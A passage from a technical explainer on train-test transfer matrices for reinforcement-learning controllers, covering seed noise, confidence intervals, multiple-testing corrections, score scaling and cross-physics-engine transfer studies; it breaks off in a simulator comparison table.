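- Extrapolation is the geometric mean of DR, DE and RE, which is the cube root of their product.

A geometric mean penalises a single bad cell heavily. Scores of 90, 90 and 10 have an ordinary average of 63 but a geometric mean of 43.

Averaged over the six tasks, some of the results were:

| Training method | Default | Interpolation | Extrapolation |
|---|---|---|---|
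| A2C | 78 | 77 | 64 |
| PPO | 78 | 71 | 48 |
| EPOpt with PPO | 85 | 85 | 59 |
| EPOpt with A2C | 2 | 8 | 2 |
| RL² with A2C | 46 | 46 | 34 |

A2C and PPO are general-purpose reinforcement-learning methods. EPOpt concentrates training on the worst episodes, and RL² gives the controller a memory so it can adapt to each environment. Packer and colleagues concluded that the general-purpose methods mostly generalised better than the specialised ones, though EPOpt combined with PPO was a partial exception. Their result is for 2018 implementations, some of which barely learned the default task.

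Packer and colleagues ran all nine cells, but their summary scores leave out RD, ED and ER, the moves from wider or more extreme training back towards the default. The scores therefore can't show asymmetry, even though the experiment measured it. They do mention that varied training sometimes gave better results in the default environment (RD) than training there did (DD).

Extreme settings were also not always harder. In Mountain Car, A2C scored 84 on interpolation and 90 on extrapolation. Many of the extreme settings combined a light car with a strong push, which made the hill easy to climb. E draws every parameter from its outer ranges at once, so it never combines an extreme mass with an ordinary force. A low score in DE therefore doesn't show which parameter caused it. Separate columns that change one parameter at a time would show this, and a few combined columns would detect interactions.

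### Checking that the environments differ enough

A grid is uninformative about transfer if the same controller wins every column. Raileanu, Goldstein and colleagues (2020), in *Fast Adaptation to New Environments via Policy-Dynamics Value Functions*, published full grids to show that their environments posed a real challenge. In one, a simulated four-legged robot walks in wind from 20 directions. They trained controllers with PPO under each wind direction and tested them under all the others. Four of the directions give a good idea of the results (average return, higher is better):

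| | Tested in wind 5 | Wind 12 | Wind 15 | Wind 18 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Trained in wind 5** | 853 | −236 | 78 | 602 |
| **Trained in wind 12** | 214 | 235 | 139 | 299 |
| **Trained in wind 15** | 131 | −71 | 571 | 546 |
| **Trained in wind 18** | 170 | −60 | 275 | 679 |

Each of these controllers is the best of the four in its own wind. In the full grid, six controllers come first in at least one column, so the best controller depends on the wind.

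Their other robot, a three-link swimmer in a current, gave a very different grid. The controller trained in current 8 came first in 18 of 20 columns. It scored 214 with the current in one direction and 25 with it in another, but the current affected the other controllers in much the same way. The controller trained in current 1 was 75 to 88 points behind in every column, which suggests a poor training run more than poor transfer.

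A simple sum separates the two cases. For environments A and B, add the two home scores and subtract the two transferred scores:

J(A,A) + J(B,B) − J(A,B) − J(B,A)

This equals the transfer loss from A to B plus the loss from B to A. If one controller is better by the same amount everywhere, or one environment is harder by the same amount for every controller, that difference cancels out. For winds 5 and 12 the sum is 1,110, more than the highest score in the grid. For currents 5 and 12 the sum is about 5, on a task where good scores are around 200. With a result like the swimmer's, the designer can widen the range, or drop the property and use the training runs for something else.

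The diagonal can also be a poor baseline. In the wind grid, the native controller came first in only five of the 20 columns. In wind 1 it scored 598, while the controller from wind 5 scored 935. The transfer loss from wind 5 to wind 1 is therefore negative, probably because training in wind 1 went badly. Each row in the published grid is a single controller, so the grid can't show how much of this was due to chance.

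### How many variants to test

Uneven training can also mislead when every controller is tested where it was trained. Jayawardana, Tang and colleagues (2022), in *The Impact of Task Underspecification in Evaluating Deep Reinforcement Learning*, looked only at these home scores, training and testing each method afresh in every variant of a task. Their main case was traffic lights, scored by average delay per vehicle relative to an untuned fixed timetable, so a score below 1 was an improvement. At a single junction in Ingolstadt, Germany, a learned method called IPPO scored 0.84. Across 164 junctions from Salt Lake City, weighted by how common each type was, it scored 1.7 and came last of six methods. A tuned fixed timetable and max pressure, a hand-written rule based on queues, both beat all four learned methods.

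The same thing happened in cart-pole, where four training methods tied with perfect scores on the standard version but differed across 576 variants. Jayawardana and colleagues argue that one variant, often chosen because it is simple, can't support a conclusion about the whole task, though they don't take the traffic results as a case against learned traffic control. The choice of variant also affects transfer losses in a train-test matrix. If a method trains badly in an environment, the native controller sets a low standard there, and an imported controller can seem to transfer well just by being less bad.

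Training on all 164 junctions is rarely practical, so they compared ways of choosing a subset. Clustering gave more reliable estimates than random sampling. It groups similar junctions, tests one from each group and gives it the whole group's weight. With half the junctions, clustering gave reasonably accurate averages, but that still requires 82 sets of training runs. A subset that estimates the average well may also leave out a rare junction where controllers trained elsewhere fail.

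### What to hold fixed

When a grid is meant to measure the effect of one property, any accidental difference between the environments can also affect the results. Mazilu and colleagues found a probable example in the published tests of Astraea, in which senders shared a link's capacity almost equally. The tests' configuration files turned on fair queueing, a setting that makes the network itself divide capacity between senders. In tests without it, senders still settled quickly but did not always get equal shares.

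Accidental differences can also create a false asymmetry. Suppose two environments both have the b = 1 motor, but the software for one of them doubles every command. That environment behaves exactly like one with the b = 2 motor, so the grid would look the same as if the motors really differed.

A change in time step has a similar effect. Suppose the controller in one environment acts only at every second step, and the motor repeats its push in between. Over two steps, with b = 1, the error becomes 1.2(1.2x + u) + u = 1.44x + 2.2u. The best gain there is 1.44/2.2 = 0.65, compared with 1.2 in the normal environment. A gain of 1.2 in the slower environment multiplies the error by −1.2 every two steps, so the error diverges. A gain of 0.65 in the normal environment multiplies the error by 0.55 at each step, for a cost of just 1.42.

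Changing the environment can change a controller's reward even when the reward function stays the same. Packer and colleagues point out that a simulated robot with a heavier torso uses a different amount of energy, which changes its reward even if it walks just as far. They counted walking 20 metres as success, a criterion that stays the same at any weight.

One way to catch such errors is to include the same environment in the matrix twice, setting it up separately each time. The two copies should show no transfer loss in either direction, apart from chance differences between training runs. Any item in the checklist below can be the property under study, as long as it is the only difference between the two environments, labelled A and B in the examples.

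| Hold fixed | Example of a slip | False asymmetry |
|---|---|---|
| Reward | B pays twice as much per step as A. | Imported controllers that lose half the native score in both environments seem to lose twice as much in B. |
| Observation order | B swaps the cart's position and velocity. | A controller that gives both numbers equal weight loses nothing, while one that relies on position alone now steers by velocity. |
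| Observation units | A gives angles in radians and B in degrees. | Controllers from A receive numbers 57 times too large in B and overreact. Controllers from B barely react in A. |
| Action scaling | B doubles every command. | Controllers from A overshoot in B. Controllers from B correct too gently in A, which may cost little. |
| Time step | Controllers act half as often in B. | Controllers from A overshoot in B, while those from B are only slow to correct errors in A. |
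| Termination rule | Episodes end when the pole tilts 12 degrees in A and 24 in B. | A controller from B that lets the pole swing to 20 degrees fails in A. Controllers from A keep their full score in B. |
| Episode length | Episodes last 200 steps in A and 500 in B. | A controller from A that drifts off the track at step 300 has a perfect home score but fails in B. A controller that lasts 500 steps in B also gets full marks in A. |

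## How many training runs and test episodes each cell needs

Setting up the same environment twice exposes errors only if the designer knows how much the results can differ by chance. A cell's result varies with both the training seeds and the test episodes, and running more episodes reduces only the noise from the episodes.

### The standard error of a cell

Suppose a designer trains S controllers in environment i, each with its own seed, and runs each of them for E episodes in environment j. The standard error of J(i,j) is the typical distance between the measured average and the one that unlimited seeds and episodes would give:

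SE = √(σ_seed²/S + σ_episode²/(S·E))

Here σ_seed is the standard deviation of the controllers' true average scores, and σ_episode is the standard deviation of one controller's scores across episodes. Raising E shrinks only the second term, so the standard error cannot fall below σ_seed/√S.

*Can Reinforcement Learning for Continuous Control Generalize Across Physics Engines?* (Mohammed and Valdenegro-Toro, 2020) measured a σ_seed of about 66, on a scale of 0 to 200, in one cart-pole cell. With 66 as a realistic value and many episodes per controller, the standard error is 6.6 for 100 seeds and 38 for 3. If σ_episode is 50, three controllers with 10 episodes each give a standard error of 39, and increasing the number of episodes to 1,000 each only reduces it to 38. Thirty controllers with one episode each give a standard error of 15, using the same 30 episodes in total as three controllers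 with 10 each.

A 95% interval is wider than the standard error suggests, especially with few seeds, because the designer has to estimate the spread from the same few runs. Patterson, Neumann and colleagues (2023), in *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning*, give the multiplier as 4.303 for three runs, compared with 1.96 for a very large number. For a measured spread of 66:

| Training seeds | Standard error | 95% interval |
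|---|---|---|
| 3 | 38 | ±164 |
| 5 | 30 | ±82 |
| 10 | 21 | ±47 |
| 30 | 12 | ±25 |
| 100 | 6.6 | ±13 |

The designer does not need to estimate the two kinds of noise separately, because each controller's average over its episodes already contains the episode noise. The standard error is the standard deviation of these S averages divided by √S. *Intercepting the Future* (2026) follows this procedure with five training seeds and 100 episodes per seed, so it calculates the standard error from five averages instead of 500 episode results.

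In the MIT lecture *Evaluation in Reinforcement Learning*, Wu (2024) described five or fewer training runs as typical but too few, and advised about 10 to 20. *PhySA* (Fu, He and colleagues, 2026) shows the danger of using fewer. Its method for making a simulated humanoid walk more smoothly reduced joint acceleration by 59.5% in one long training run. Over three seeds the reduction was 7.2%, which chance could easily explain (p = 0.45). The three runs started from scratch while the long one continued from an earlier checkpoint, so luck may not account for the whole difference.

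### When some seeds succeed and others fail

In some cells, the mean is far from every controller's score. For example, if six of ten cart-pole controllers last all 500 steps in a new environment and the other four drop the pole after 50, the mean is 320 steps.

Rare failures take more training runs to detect. Patterson and colleagues studied DQN, a standard reinforcement-learning method, on a task called PuddleWorld, where about 5% of training runs ended with very low scores. A set of ten runs will include none of these failures about 60% of the time (0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.6), which makes the average look too high and the spread too small. They needed about 20 runs for a reliable interval and 30 for an accurate mean.

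For an all-or-nothing cell, counting the seeds that reach a set pass mark is more informative. Six passes out of ten give a 95% interval of 31% to 83% for the chance that a new training run will pass. Ten out of ten raises the lower end only to 72%. *Temporal-Causal Inference for Reinforcement Learning via Automata Learning* (2026) uses such intervals with 50 seeds, where the lower end is 92.9% if all 50 pass. Plotting each controller's score as a dot also makes the two groups easy to see.

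Wu recommends measuring typical performance with the interquartile mean, which drops the highest and lowest quarters of the runs. Patterson and colleagues are more cautious, because the dropped runs may be the catastrophic ones. The main purpose of the grid is to find failures, so their objection is strong here. In a cell with 20 controllers, the interquartile mean could ignore five complete failures.

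### Success rates on robots

On a real robot, an episode often ends simply in success or failure. If one controller succeeds in 14 of 20 trials, its measured success rate is 70%. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (2026), a survey of work on robot hands, uses the Wilson interval for such rates. For a measured rate p in n trials, with z = 1.96 for 95% confidence, its two ends are

[2np + z² ± z√(4np(1 − p) + z²)] / [2(n + z²)]

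For 14 out of 20 this gives 48% to 85%. The controller might fail half the time or only about one time in seven.

Many published cells are even smaller. In that survey, the papers that reported the number of real trials per task or condition most often used ten. Narrowing the interval to about ten percentage points on either side takes around 100 trials. Comparing two controllers takes more trials. According to *Physical AI* (2026), a test needs about 356 independent trials of each controller to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference between success rates of 60% and 70%.

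*From 12 to 200 Demonstrations* (Cowling, 2026) measured this noise by testing the same controllers twice on a robot arm, using the same ten object placements. The two results differed by an average of two successes out of ten. Chance alone would produce an average difference of about 1.8 for a controller that succeeds half the time, so a gap of this size between two controllers is very weak evidence that one is better.

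Small differences between simulated success rates can also be due to chance. Hu, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Workhorse*, used one set of human demonstrations to train controllers for two humanoid robots, the Unitree G1 and the larger H2. In 100 simulated episodes per robot, the H2 completed a box-moving task 83% of the time and the G1 77%. The 95% interval for the difference runs from about −5 to +17 points, and Hu and colleagues note that the gap is smaller than the uncertainty, so these results don't show that the H2's more human proportions helped. Detecting a six-point difference at these rates would take roughly 700 episodes per robot. Even then, the result would apply only to these controllers, because Hu and colleagues report no repeat training with other seeds.

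A Wilson interval for one controller does not account for randomness in training. In *A Careful Examination of Large Behavior Models for Multitask Dexterous Manipulation* (2025), a team at the Toyota Research Institute ran 50 real or 200 simulated episodes per task, controller and condition, far more than usual. The team warned that its intervals still do not capture this randomness.

Pooling trials from several controllers can make the results look more precise than they are. The four SmolVLA controllers in *Does Validation Loss Predict Real-Robot Success?* started moving in 2, 3, 6 and 10 of their ten attempts. Treating these results as 21 successes in 40 independent trials gives an interval of 38% to 67%. For predicting how another training run would turn out, the right calculation treats them as results from four different controllers, which gives a standard error of 18 percentage points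 and an interval covering the whole range from 0 to 100%.

### Correlated rows and asymmetry

Every cell in a row uses the same controllers, so errors in those cells are correlated. A bad training run can lower the scores across the whole row, as probably happened with the swimmer trained in current 1. Cells in different rows use controllers from separate training runs.

Correlation affects any estimate that combines cells. To measure asymmetry between environments A and B, subtract the transfer loss from B to A from the loss from A to B:

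[J(B,B) − J(A,B)] − [J(A,A) − J(B,A)]

This uses four cells. Grouping them by row gives

[J(B,A) + J(B,B)] − [J(A,A) + J(A,B)]

The asymmetry is therefore the total of row B minus the total of row A. If unlucky seeds lower both cells in row B by 10 points, the estimated asymmetry falls by 20 points, but the sum of the two transfer losses doesn't change because the errors cancel.

Suppose scores have a standard deviation of 0.2 across seeds, each row has ten controllers, and a controller's scores in A and B have a correlation of 0.8. The standard error is then 0.06 for the sum of the two losses but 0.17 for the asymmetry. Treating the four cells as independent would give 0.13 for both. The same grid can therefore show clearly that performance drops in transfer, but not which direction is worse.

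A bootstrap, which estimates uncertainty by resampling the data, can account for these correlations if it resamples whole controllers:

1. In each row, draw S controllers at random with replacement, so that some may appear twice and others not at all.
2. For each controller drawn, take its scores from every column.
3. Recalculate the cells and the asymmetry.
4. Repeat this about 10,000 times and take the range that contains the middle 95% of the results.

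Patterson and colleagues recommend this kind of bootstrap over training runs as the default for most comparisons. Resampling each cell separately would break the connection between the cells in a row. The method needs a reasonable number of seeds, since three controllers can form only ten different resamples. *How Much, Then Where* (2026) used three seeds and warned that this made its intervals only approximate.

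If all controllers face the same start states, an unusually hard set lowers all their scores. Resampling only the controllers doesn't account for this effect. *Evaluating Agents Across Runtime Contracts* (2026) handles the same problem in tests of software agents by resampling the seeds and the test tasks independently. Sharing start states is still a good idea because it makes comparisons within a column fairer.

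Sharing training seeds between rows may also help. In *What Transfers from Judging Grasps?* (2026), two versions of a robot controller were trained with matching seeds and data order. Their success rates had standard deviations of about 0.7 and 0.8 points across three seeds, while the difference between matched runs varied by less than 0.2 points. However, each row of a grid uses a different training environment, so runs that start with the same random weights may soon have little in common. If their scores remain correlated, the bootstrap should draw the same seed numbers in every row to preserve the pairing.

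### Testing many cells at once

A grid of N environments has N(N − 1) off-diagonal cells, each with a transfer loss to test. With ten environments, testing all 90 losses at the usual 5% level would produce an average of 4.5 false alarms even if no controller lost anything in transfer. With 20 environments, there are 380 cells and about 19 false alarms.

The Bonferroni correction divides the 5% significance level by the number of tests. For 90 cells, each test uses a level of about 0.06%, which makes intervals about 1.8 times as wide with many seeds, and wider still with few. The correction remains valid when the cells are correlated. The number of tests must include everything the designer examined. *Position* (2024), a paper on benchmarking in reinforcement learning, found that dividing only by the number of algorithms made intervals fail too often with small samples, so it also divided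 by the number of environments.

The Benjamini–Hochberg correction, which Fu and colleagues used, is less strict. It limits the expected share of false alarms among the cells a designer flags, rather than the chance of any false alarm. This suits a first pass over a large grid, where missing a real failure may be worse than investigating a false one.

The largest transfer loss in a noisy grid also tends to be an overestimate, because the worst of 90 cells is likely to be one with unlucky training runs. A designer can check it by training new controllers for the two relevant rows from fresh seeds and calculating the loss from those controllers alone. This check needs no correction for the other 89 cells because it tests a single loss chosen in advance.

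### What a grid costs

With N environments and S seeds, a full grid needs N·S training runs and N²·S evaluations, each of E episodes. Ten environments with ten seeds require 100 training runs and 1,000 evaluations.

In simulation, training usually takes much more computation than testing. Suppose a grid has 10 environments, with 10 training runs in each. If each run takes 10 million steps and each evaluation consists of 100 episodes of 500 steps, the grid needs a billion steps of training and 50 million of testing, which adds only 5%. Testing grows with the square of the number of environments, but it would not equal training until the grid had 200 environments. Using fewer rows, and so training in fewer environments, therefore saves the most computation.

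If controllers are trained in simulation and tested on hardware, testing takes most of the effort. Five training environments, five seeds and 20 trials per controller require 500 trials for each physical column, or more than eight hours at one minute per trial. Five physical columns require 2,500 trials. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* reports an evaluation of about that size that took more than 100 hours of human labour at three institutions. Cowling's 1,340 trials on one inexpensive arm took 17 days.

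When trials are the main constraint, spreading them over more controllers gives a more precise estimate of the average success rate. Suppose success rates average 60% and vary between seeds with a standard deviation of 25 points. With 60 trials in total, testing three controllers 20 times each gives a standard error of 15 points, while testing 20 controllers three times each gives 8. But three trials are far too few to approve any one controller, so an engineer who has already chosen which controller to install should run all the trials on that one.

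Sequential tests can also reduce the number of trials needed. An engineer checks the results after every trial and stops once the evidence is strong enough under a rule fixed in advance. Without such a rule, stopping as soon as a difference looks significant raises the false-alarm rate. *Dexterous Robotic Hands in the Foundation-Model Era* (2026) reports that one sequential test, STEP, needs up to 32% fewer trials than earlier procedures. Giving partial credit for progress can reduce the number even more. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* cites a case in which 18 trials with a graded score established a difference that would have taken 80 trials with pass-or-fail scoring.

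## Reading rows, columns and the diagonal on a common scale

Even with plenty of runs and trials in every cell, comparing the wrong cells can lead to a wrong conclusion. Two cells in the same column come from one environment, with the same reward, start states and difficulty, so they can be compared without rescaling, and the higher score belongs to the better set of controllers. Two cells in the same row come from the same controllers in different environments. If the second score is lower, the controllers may have transferred badly, but the second environment may also be harder or give smaller rewards, so comparisons along a row need a common scale. Two scores on the diagonal differ in both controllers and environment, so the gap between them is poor evidence about transfer.

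### Three measures

Take controllers trained in environment i and tested in environment j. Their drop from home is

J(i,i) − J(i,j)

This compares two cells in the same row and matches the generalisation gap in the survey by Kirk and colleagues. It is easy to calculate because it needs no controllers trained in j. But, like a one-row sweep, it counts any difference in difficulty between the environments as a failure of the controllers.

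The transfer loss,

J(j,j) − J(i,j)

compares two cells in a column. The native controllers face the same difficulty as the imported ones, so it cancels out, as does any constant added to every score in j. The transfer loss misleads when the native controllers trained badly, as one probably did in wind 1 of the earlier grid. It also keeps the units of its column, which matters when environments pay different rewards for the same behaviour.

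The third measure puts each column on its own scale before any comparison:

scaled score = [J(i,j) − J(random,j)] / [J(ref,j) − J(random,j)]

J(random,j) is the score from choosing actions at random in j, and J(ref,j) is the score of a reference controller, a simple fixed rule that the designer runs in every environment. A scaled score of 0 means the controller does no better than random action, 1 means it matches the reference, and a score above 1 means it does better than the reference. Adding a constant to the rewards in j, or multiplying them by a positive constant, does not change the scaled scores. If the reference beats random action, scaling also preserves the ranking within each column.

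The first two measures are closely related:

drop from home = transfer loss + J(i,i) − J(j,j)

The two measures agree when the two home scores are equal. Even when they are not, the losses in both directions add up to the same total by either measure, because the difference between the home scores cancels. The measures can therefore disagree only about how much of the total belongs to each direction, which is what a reader looking for asymmetry wants to know.

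Aleksandrowicz and Jaworek-Korjakowska (2024), in *Metrics for Assessing Generalization of Deep Reinforcement Learning in Parameterized Environments*, proposed expressing the change from home as a ratio or in decibels (a logarithmic scale) instead of as a difference. They trained three methods on ten simulated tasks, tested them on slightly modified versions, and found that the new measures made large falls in performance easier to see. But a ratio only makes sense if the scoring scale has a meaningful zero. A controller that scores −452 at home and −1,985 elsewhere has a ratio of 4.4, which looks like an improvement. If one score is positive and the other negative, the ratio is negative and has no logarithm. Both problems occur in the robot results below.

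### A case where raw and scaled scores disagree

Suppose an engineer trains traffic-light controllers at a busy junction and a quiet one. The score is the number of vehicles that get through per hour, and the reference is a fixed timetable. The figures are invented, and scaled scores are in brackets.

| | Tested at the busy junction | Tested at the quiet junction |
|---|---|---|
| **Random signals** | 1,000 (0) | 200 (0) |
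| **Fixed timetable** | 1,800 (1) | 300 (1) |
| **Trained at the busy junction** | 2,000 (1.25) | 220 (0.20) |
| **Trained at the quiet junction** | 1,800 (1.00) | 320 (1.20) |

The raw change in throughput when a controller leaves the junction where it was trained is useless here, because nearly all of it is due to the amount of traffic at each junction. Throughput falls by 1,780 vehicles per hour when controllers from the busy junction move, and rises by 1,480 when controllers from the quiet junction do.

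Raw transfer losses are more sensible. Moving a controller from the quiet junction to the busy one loses 200 vehicles per hour compared with the native controllers, and the opposite move loses 100. On the scaled scores, however, the move to the busy junction loses 0.25 and the move to the quiet one loses 1.00, so scaling reverses which direction looks worse.

Both results are correct, but they suit different decisions. A city that wants to move as many vehicles as possible should care more about the figure of 200. An engineer who wants to know whether the controller still does its job should look at the scaled scores, because the controller trained at the busy junction is barely better than random signals at the quiet one.

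### Choosing the two ends of the scale

Any error in the random or reference score affects the whole column, so both need many test episodes. Such errors matter most when the reference only just beats random action. If the timetable at the quiet junction had let through 220 vehicles instead of 300, the gap would be 20 vehicles and the same loss of 100 vehicles would give a scaled loss of 5.0. If the engineer knew that gap only to within 10 vehicles, the scaled loss could be anywhere from 3.3 to 10.

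The reference should also suit all the environments about equally well. If the timetable had been tuned for the busy junction and let through 2,000 vehicles there, the scaled loss in that column would fall from 0.25 to 0.20, even though the learned controllers had not changed. Choosing the reference before looking at the grid keeps researchers from picking one because it gives the answer they prefer.

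Random action is sometimes a bad zero point for the scale. In the earlier motor example, the error grows by 20% per step without control, so its square grows by 44%. After 100 steps the squared error is about 10¹⁶, and random pushes would make it larger still. If random action scores 0 and a working controller scores 1, costs of 2.08 and 5.26 both score almost exactly 1. Capping the cost per step would help, as would using a different score, such as the share of steps with the error below some limit.

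Scores can need scaling even when environments share the same range, such as 0 to 100% success, because 70% could be excellent in one environment and no better than random in another. For this reason, one grid of video-streaming controllers, described later, sets the score of random action to 0 and that of a simple fixed rule to 1.

### The same tasks in different physics engines

The 2020 study by Mohammed and Valdenegro-Toro shows how much the choice of measure can matter. They took five standard tasks that already existed in more than one physics engine (software that calculates how simulated bodies move and collide), trained controllers in each version and tested them in all versions of the same task. Cart-pole had three versions, one using the Bullet engine, one using the ODE engine, and one using equations written directly into Gym, a popular collection of test environments. The other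 four tasks each had a Bullet version and a MuJoCo version.

The researchers trained 2,400 controllers, using two or three reinforcement-learning methods per task and 100 training seeds for each combination. Every controller had the same small network and ran for 100 test episodes in each version. They did not tune the training settings because they wanted to compare transfer rather than the methods.

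With PPO, one of these methods, the cart-pole averages were:

| | Tested in Bullet | Tested in Gym | Tested in ODE |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Trained in Bullet** | 195 | 26 | 13 |
| **Trained in Gym** | 18 | 193 | 76 |
| **Trained in ODE** | 23 | 118 | 195 |

The Farama Foundation gives 200 steps as the limit in the older version of cart-pole, so all three home scores are close to the maximum. No other cell is above 118. Because the home scores are nearly equal, the drop from home is close to the transfer loss. From ODE to Gym, for instance, the drop is 77 and the loss is 75.

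The transfer loss from Gym to ODE is 119, so the two directions differ by 44 points. The standard error of that difference is at most about 9, even if each controller's scores in the two versions were perfectly correlated. The difference is therefore unlikely to be due to chance, though three seeds per row would have been too few to show this.

Transfer loss depends partly on how well the native controllers score, as the cart-pole results for DQN and PPO show. DQN's controllers from ODE scored 117 in Gym and PPO's scored 118, so an engineer who needed a working controller in Gym would get practically the same result from either. But DQN's native controllers in Gym scored only 126, compared with 193 for PPO's, so the transfer loss is 9 for DQN and 75 for PPO.

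### When the two losses point opposite ways

In the inverted pendulum task, the controller again balances a pole on a cart, and the highest score in the study is 200. With the SAC method, controllers trained in Bullet scored 153 there and 2 in MuJoCo, while controllers trained in MuJoCo scored 199 there and 130 in Bullet. The transfer loss is 197 from Bullet to MuJoCo and 23 the other way. The drops from home are 150 and 69, a smaller difference in the same direction.

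With another method, DDPG, the controllers trained in Bullet scored 175 at home and 6 in MuJoCo. Those trained in MuJoCo scored 17 at home and 105 in Bullet. The drop from home is therefore 169 points for the move from Bullet to MuJoCo, while the opposite move shows a gain of 88. The transfer loss, however, is only 11 points for the move from Bullet to MuJoCo and 70 for the opposite move.

The main cause is that DDPG did not learn the task in MuJoCo, although SAC's score of 199 shows that the task can be done there. DDPG's transfer loss from Bullet to MuJoCo is only 11 because its native MuJoCo controllers also score poorly. The controllers from Bullet do not work in MuJoCo, where they score 6 out of 200. One remedy is to compare imported controllers with the best native controllers from any method. DDPG's loss is then 194 from Bullet to MuJoCo and 77 from MuJoCo to Bullet, so the larger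 loss is in the same direction as for SAC.

The Bullet column is odd too. The controllers that DDPG, SAC and a third method, TD3, trained in MuJoCo had home scores of 17, 199 and 199, yet they scored 105, 130 and 112 in Bullet, so whether training had worked in MuJoCo made little difference. Perhaps the pole takes longer to fall in Bullet, so that even a poor controller collects many points. Scoring a random controller would have tested this, but Mohammed and Valdenegro-Toro did not include one. The weakest SAC and TD3 controllers trained in Bullet scored about 50 there. If random action also scored 50, DDPG's 105 would be 42% of the way from random to TD3's home score of 182, whereas dividing the raw scores gives 58%.

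Episode length also limits the comparison. According to Gym's *Inverted Pendulum* page, version 1 of the task raised the limit to 1,000 steps. If scores stop at 200, a controller that would drop the pole soon afterwards gets the same score as one that would keep it up for 1,000 steps.

### Is MuJoCo the best engine to train in?

Mohammed and Valdenegro-Toro concluded that MuJoCo is the best engine for training controllers that transfer to other engines, and that none of the methods generalise when trained in Bullet. The following table gives both losses for every task that had a MuJoCo version. A negative drop means that the controllers scored higher outside their training engine.

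| Task and method | Transfer loss, Bullet to MuJoCo | Transfer loss, MuJoCo to Bullet | Drop from home, Bullet to MuJoCo | Drop from home, MuJoCo to Bullet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum, DDPG | 11 | 70 | 169 | −88 |
| Pendulum, TD3 | 197 | 70 | 180 | 87 |
| Pendulum, SAC | 197 | 23 | 150 | 69 |
| Double pendulum, DDPG | 1,649 | 1,087 | 1,376 | 1,361 |
| Double pendulum, PPO | 1,614 | 715 | 1,760 | 569 |
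| Half cheetah, VPG | 790 | 393 | 1,308 | −125 |
| Half cheetah, TRPO | 495 | 701 | 1,533 | −337 |
| Ant, TD3 | 2,006 | 1,667 | 3,419 | 255 |
| Ant, SAC | 292 | 508 | 1,111 | −311 |

(For TRPO, the published table has a score of +1,153 for controllers moved from MuJoCo to Bullet. The text puts most of those scores between −500 and −3,000, so the table has probably lost a minus sign, and the figures here use −1,153.)

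Controllers trained in MuJoCo lose less in all nine rows when measured by the drop from home, although the DDPG double pendulum is practically a tie, but in only six when measured by the transfer loss. The original discussion relies heavily on the drop from home. For example, it describes TD3's controllers for the ant, a four-legged robot, as transferring well from MuJoCo to Bullet because they keep around 60% of their home score. Those controllers scored 345 in Bullet, which is 58% of their home score of 600 but only 17% of the 2,012 that native controllers achieved there.

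The rows also differ in units. According to Gym's *Inverted Double Pendulum* page, the controller earns a reward of 10 for each step that the second pole stays upright, minus penalties. PPO's loss of 1,614 in MuJoCo therefore equals roughly 160 steps, which is less than SAC's loss of 197 on the single pendulum.

The same problem can affect comparisons between the two directions within one row. On the ant task, TD3's home score is 3.4 times as high in Bullet as in MuJoCo, and SAC's is 7 times as high. If Bullet gives higher scores for the same walking, the raw figures exaggerate the losses there. Dividing SAC's two losses by the home scores in their own columns gives 2.1 for the move to MuJoCo and 0.53 for the move to Bullet, which reverses the order in the table. But the ratio between the engines' home scores differs widely between the two methods, so home scores are not a reliable scale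 either. The score of a fixed rule that walks badly but steadily in both versions would have been a better scale.

The results for half cheetah, a two-legged running robot, provide almost no evidence about transfer. In Gym's MuJoCo version, the reward is forward speed minus a penalty for effort, so a robot that did nothing would score about zero. After training in MuJoCo, VPG's controllers averaged −1,004 there and TRPO's averaged −1,490. Comparing these scores with a motionless robot's would have shown that the controllers had not learned to run. The difference of 206 between TRPO's two transfer losses also has a standard error of at least 140, so it could easily be chance.

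The strongest evidence for MuJoCo comes from the two pendulum tasks. Controllers trained in Bullet failed almost completely in MuJoCo, while those trained in MuJoCo often kept much of the native score in Bullet. However, these tests compared MuJoCo only with Bullet, and the cart-pole grid did not include MuJoCo, so the results support calling it better than Bullet but not the best engine overall. They also do not show that the engine itself caused the difference.

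### What differed besides the engine

Mohammed and Valdenegro-Toro say that the versions of a task implement the same dynamics in theory, and that failures most likely come from how the engines handle those dynamics. But programmers rewrote the MuJoCo tasks for Bullet rather than only swapping the physics engine. They did this so that people could use the tasks without the paid licence that MuJoCo used to require. *bullet-gym*, one collection of these rewritten tasks, describes its environments as reimplementations.

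Mohammed and Valdenegro-Toro expected the ant to transfer poorly to MuJoCo because, they say, most of the variables in the Bullet version's observations are dummies. *AntMuJoCoEnv-v0 contains many unnecessary states*, a discussion among users of one Bullet collection, explains how such dummies can arise. MuJoCo's ant has 111 observations, 84 of which are external forces and torques, six for each of 14 parts. The maintainer could not find out what some of the values meant, so he added zeros to make the Bullet observation the same length.

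This padding could cause asymmetric transfer even without any difference in physics. If an input is always zero during training, the usual learning rule leaves its weights at their random starting values. When a controller trained in Bullet then receives real forces in MuJoCo, those weights turn the forces into meaningless changes in its actions. A controller trained in MuJoCo loses some information when it receives zeros in Bullet, but it also often received zeros during training, whenever a part was not touching anything.

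This may not have happened. According to another comment in the same discussion, MuJoCo 2.0 also returned zeros for the contact forces. If so, the padding would have done no harm. Mohammed and Valdenegro-Toro do not report which version of MuJoCo or which Bullet collection they used. The maintainer did not expect the two engines to respond identically to the same actions, but he hoped that controllers trained in MuJoCo would perform similarly in Bullet. Transfer in that direction usually worked better in the study.

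Cart-pole may have a similar problem. Controllers moved between Bullet and either of the other versions averaged at most 26 steps, while those moved between Gym and ODE averaged 76 and 118. Bullet's physics might be very different, but a different order of observations or a different push force would produce the same pattern, so the scores alone are not enough to identify the cause.

### Two simulators with a shared task

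Later studies have had more control over the task. In *UniLab*, Jia, Cao and colleagues (2026) describe a robot-training system that can run its tasks in either of two simulators, MuJoCoUni and MotrixSim. For four tasks with the Unitree G1 humanoid, they trained one controller in each simulator and tested each controller in both, with 100 episodes per cell.

Jia and colleagues' scoring rule reverses the usual advice about rows and columns. The reward weights differ between the simulators, so they score each controller everywhere with the weights from its own training. Both scores in a row then use the same reward, and a change between them reflects the move to another simulator. The scores in a column use different rewards, so a transfer loss calculated from them is meaningless. Their table's caption treats all four returns for a task as comparable, which doesn't fit this rule.

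The shuttle run, in which the robot imitates a recorded motion, shows the problem:

| Trained in | Tested in | Return | Episodes finished | Average joint error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MotrixSim | MotrixSim | 45.8 | 100% | 5.15 cm |
| MotrixSim | MuJoCoUni | 42.3 | 92% | 5.68 cm |
| MuJoCoUni | MuJoCoUni | 32.6 | 97% | 5.19 cm |
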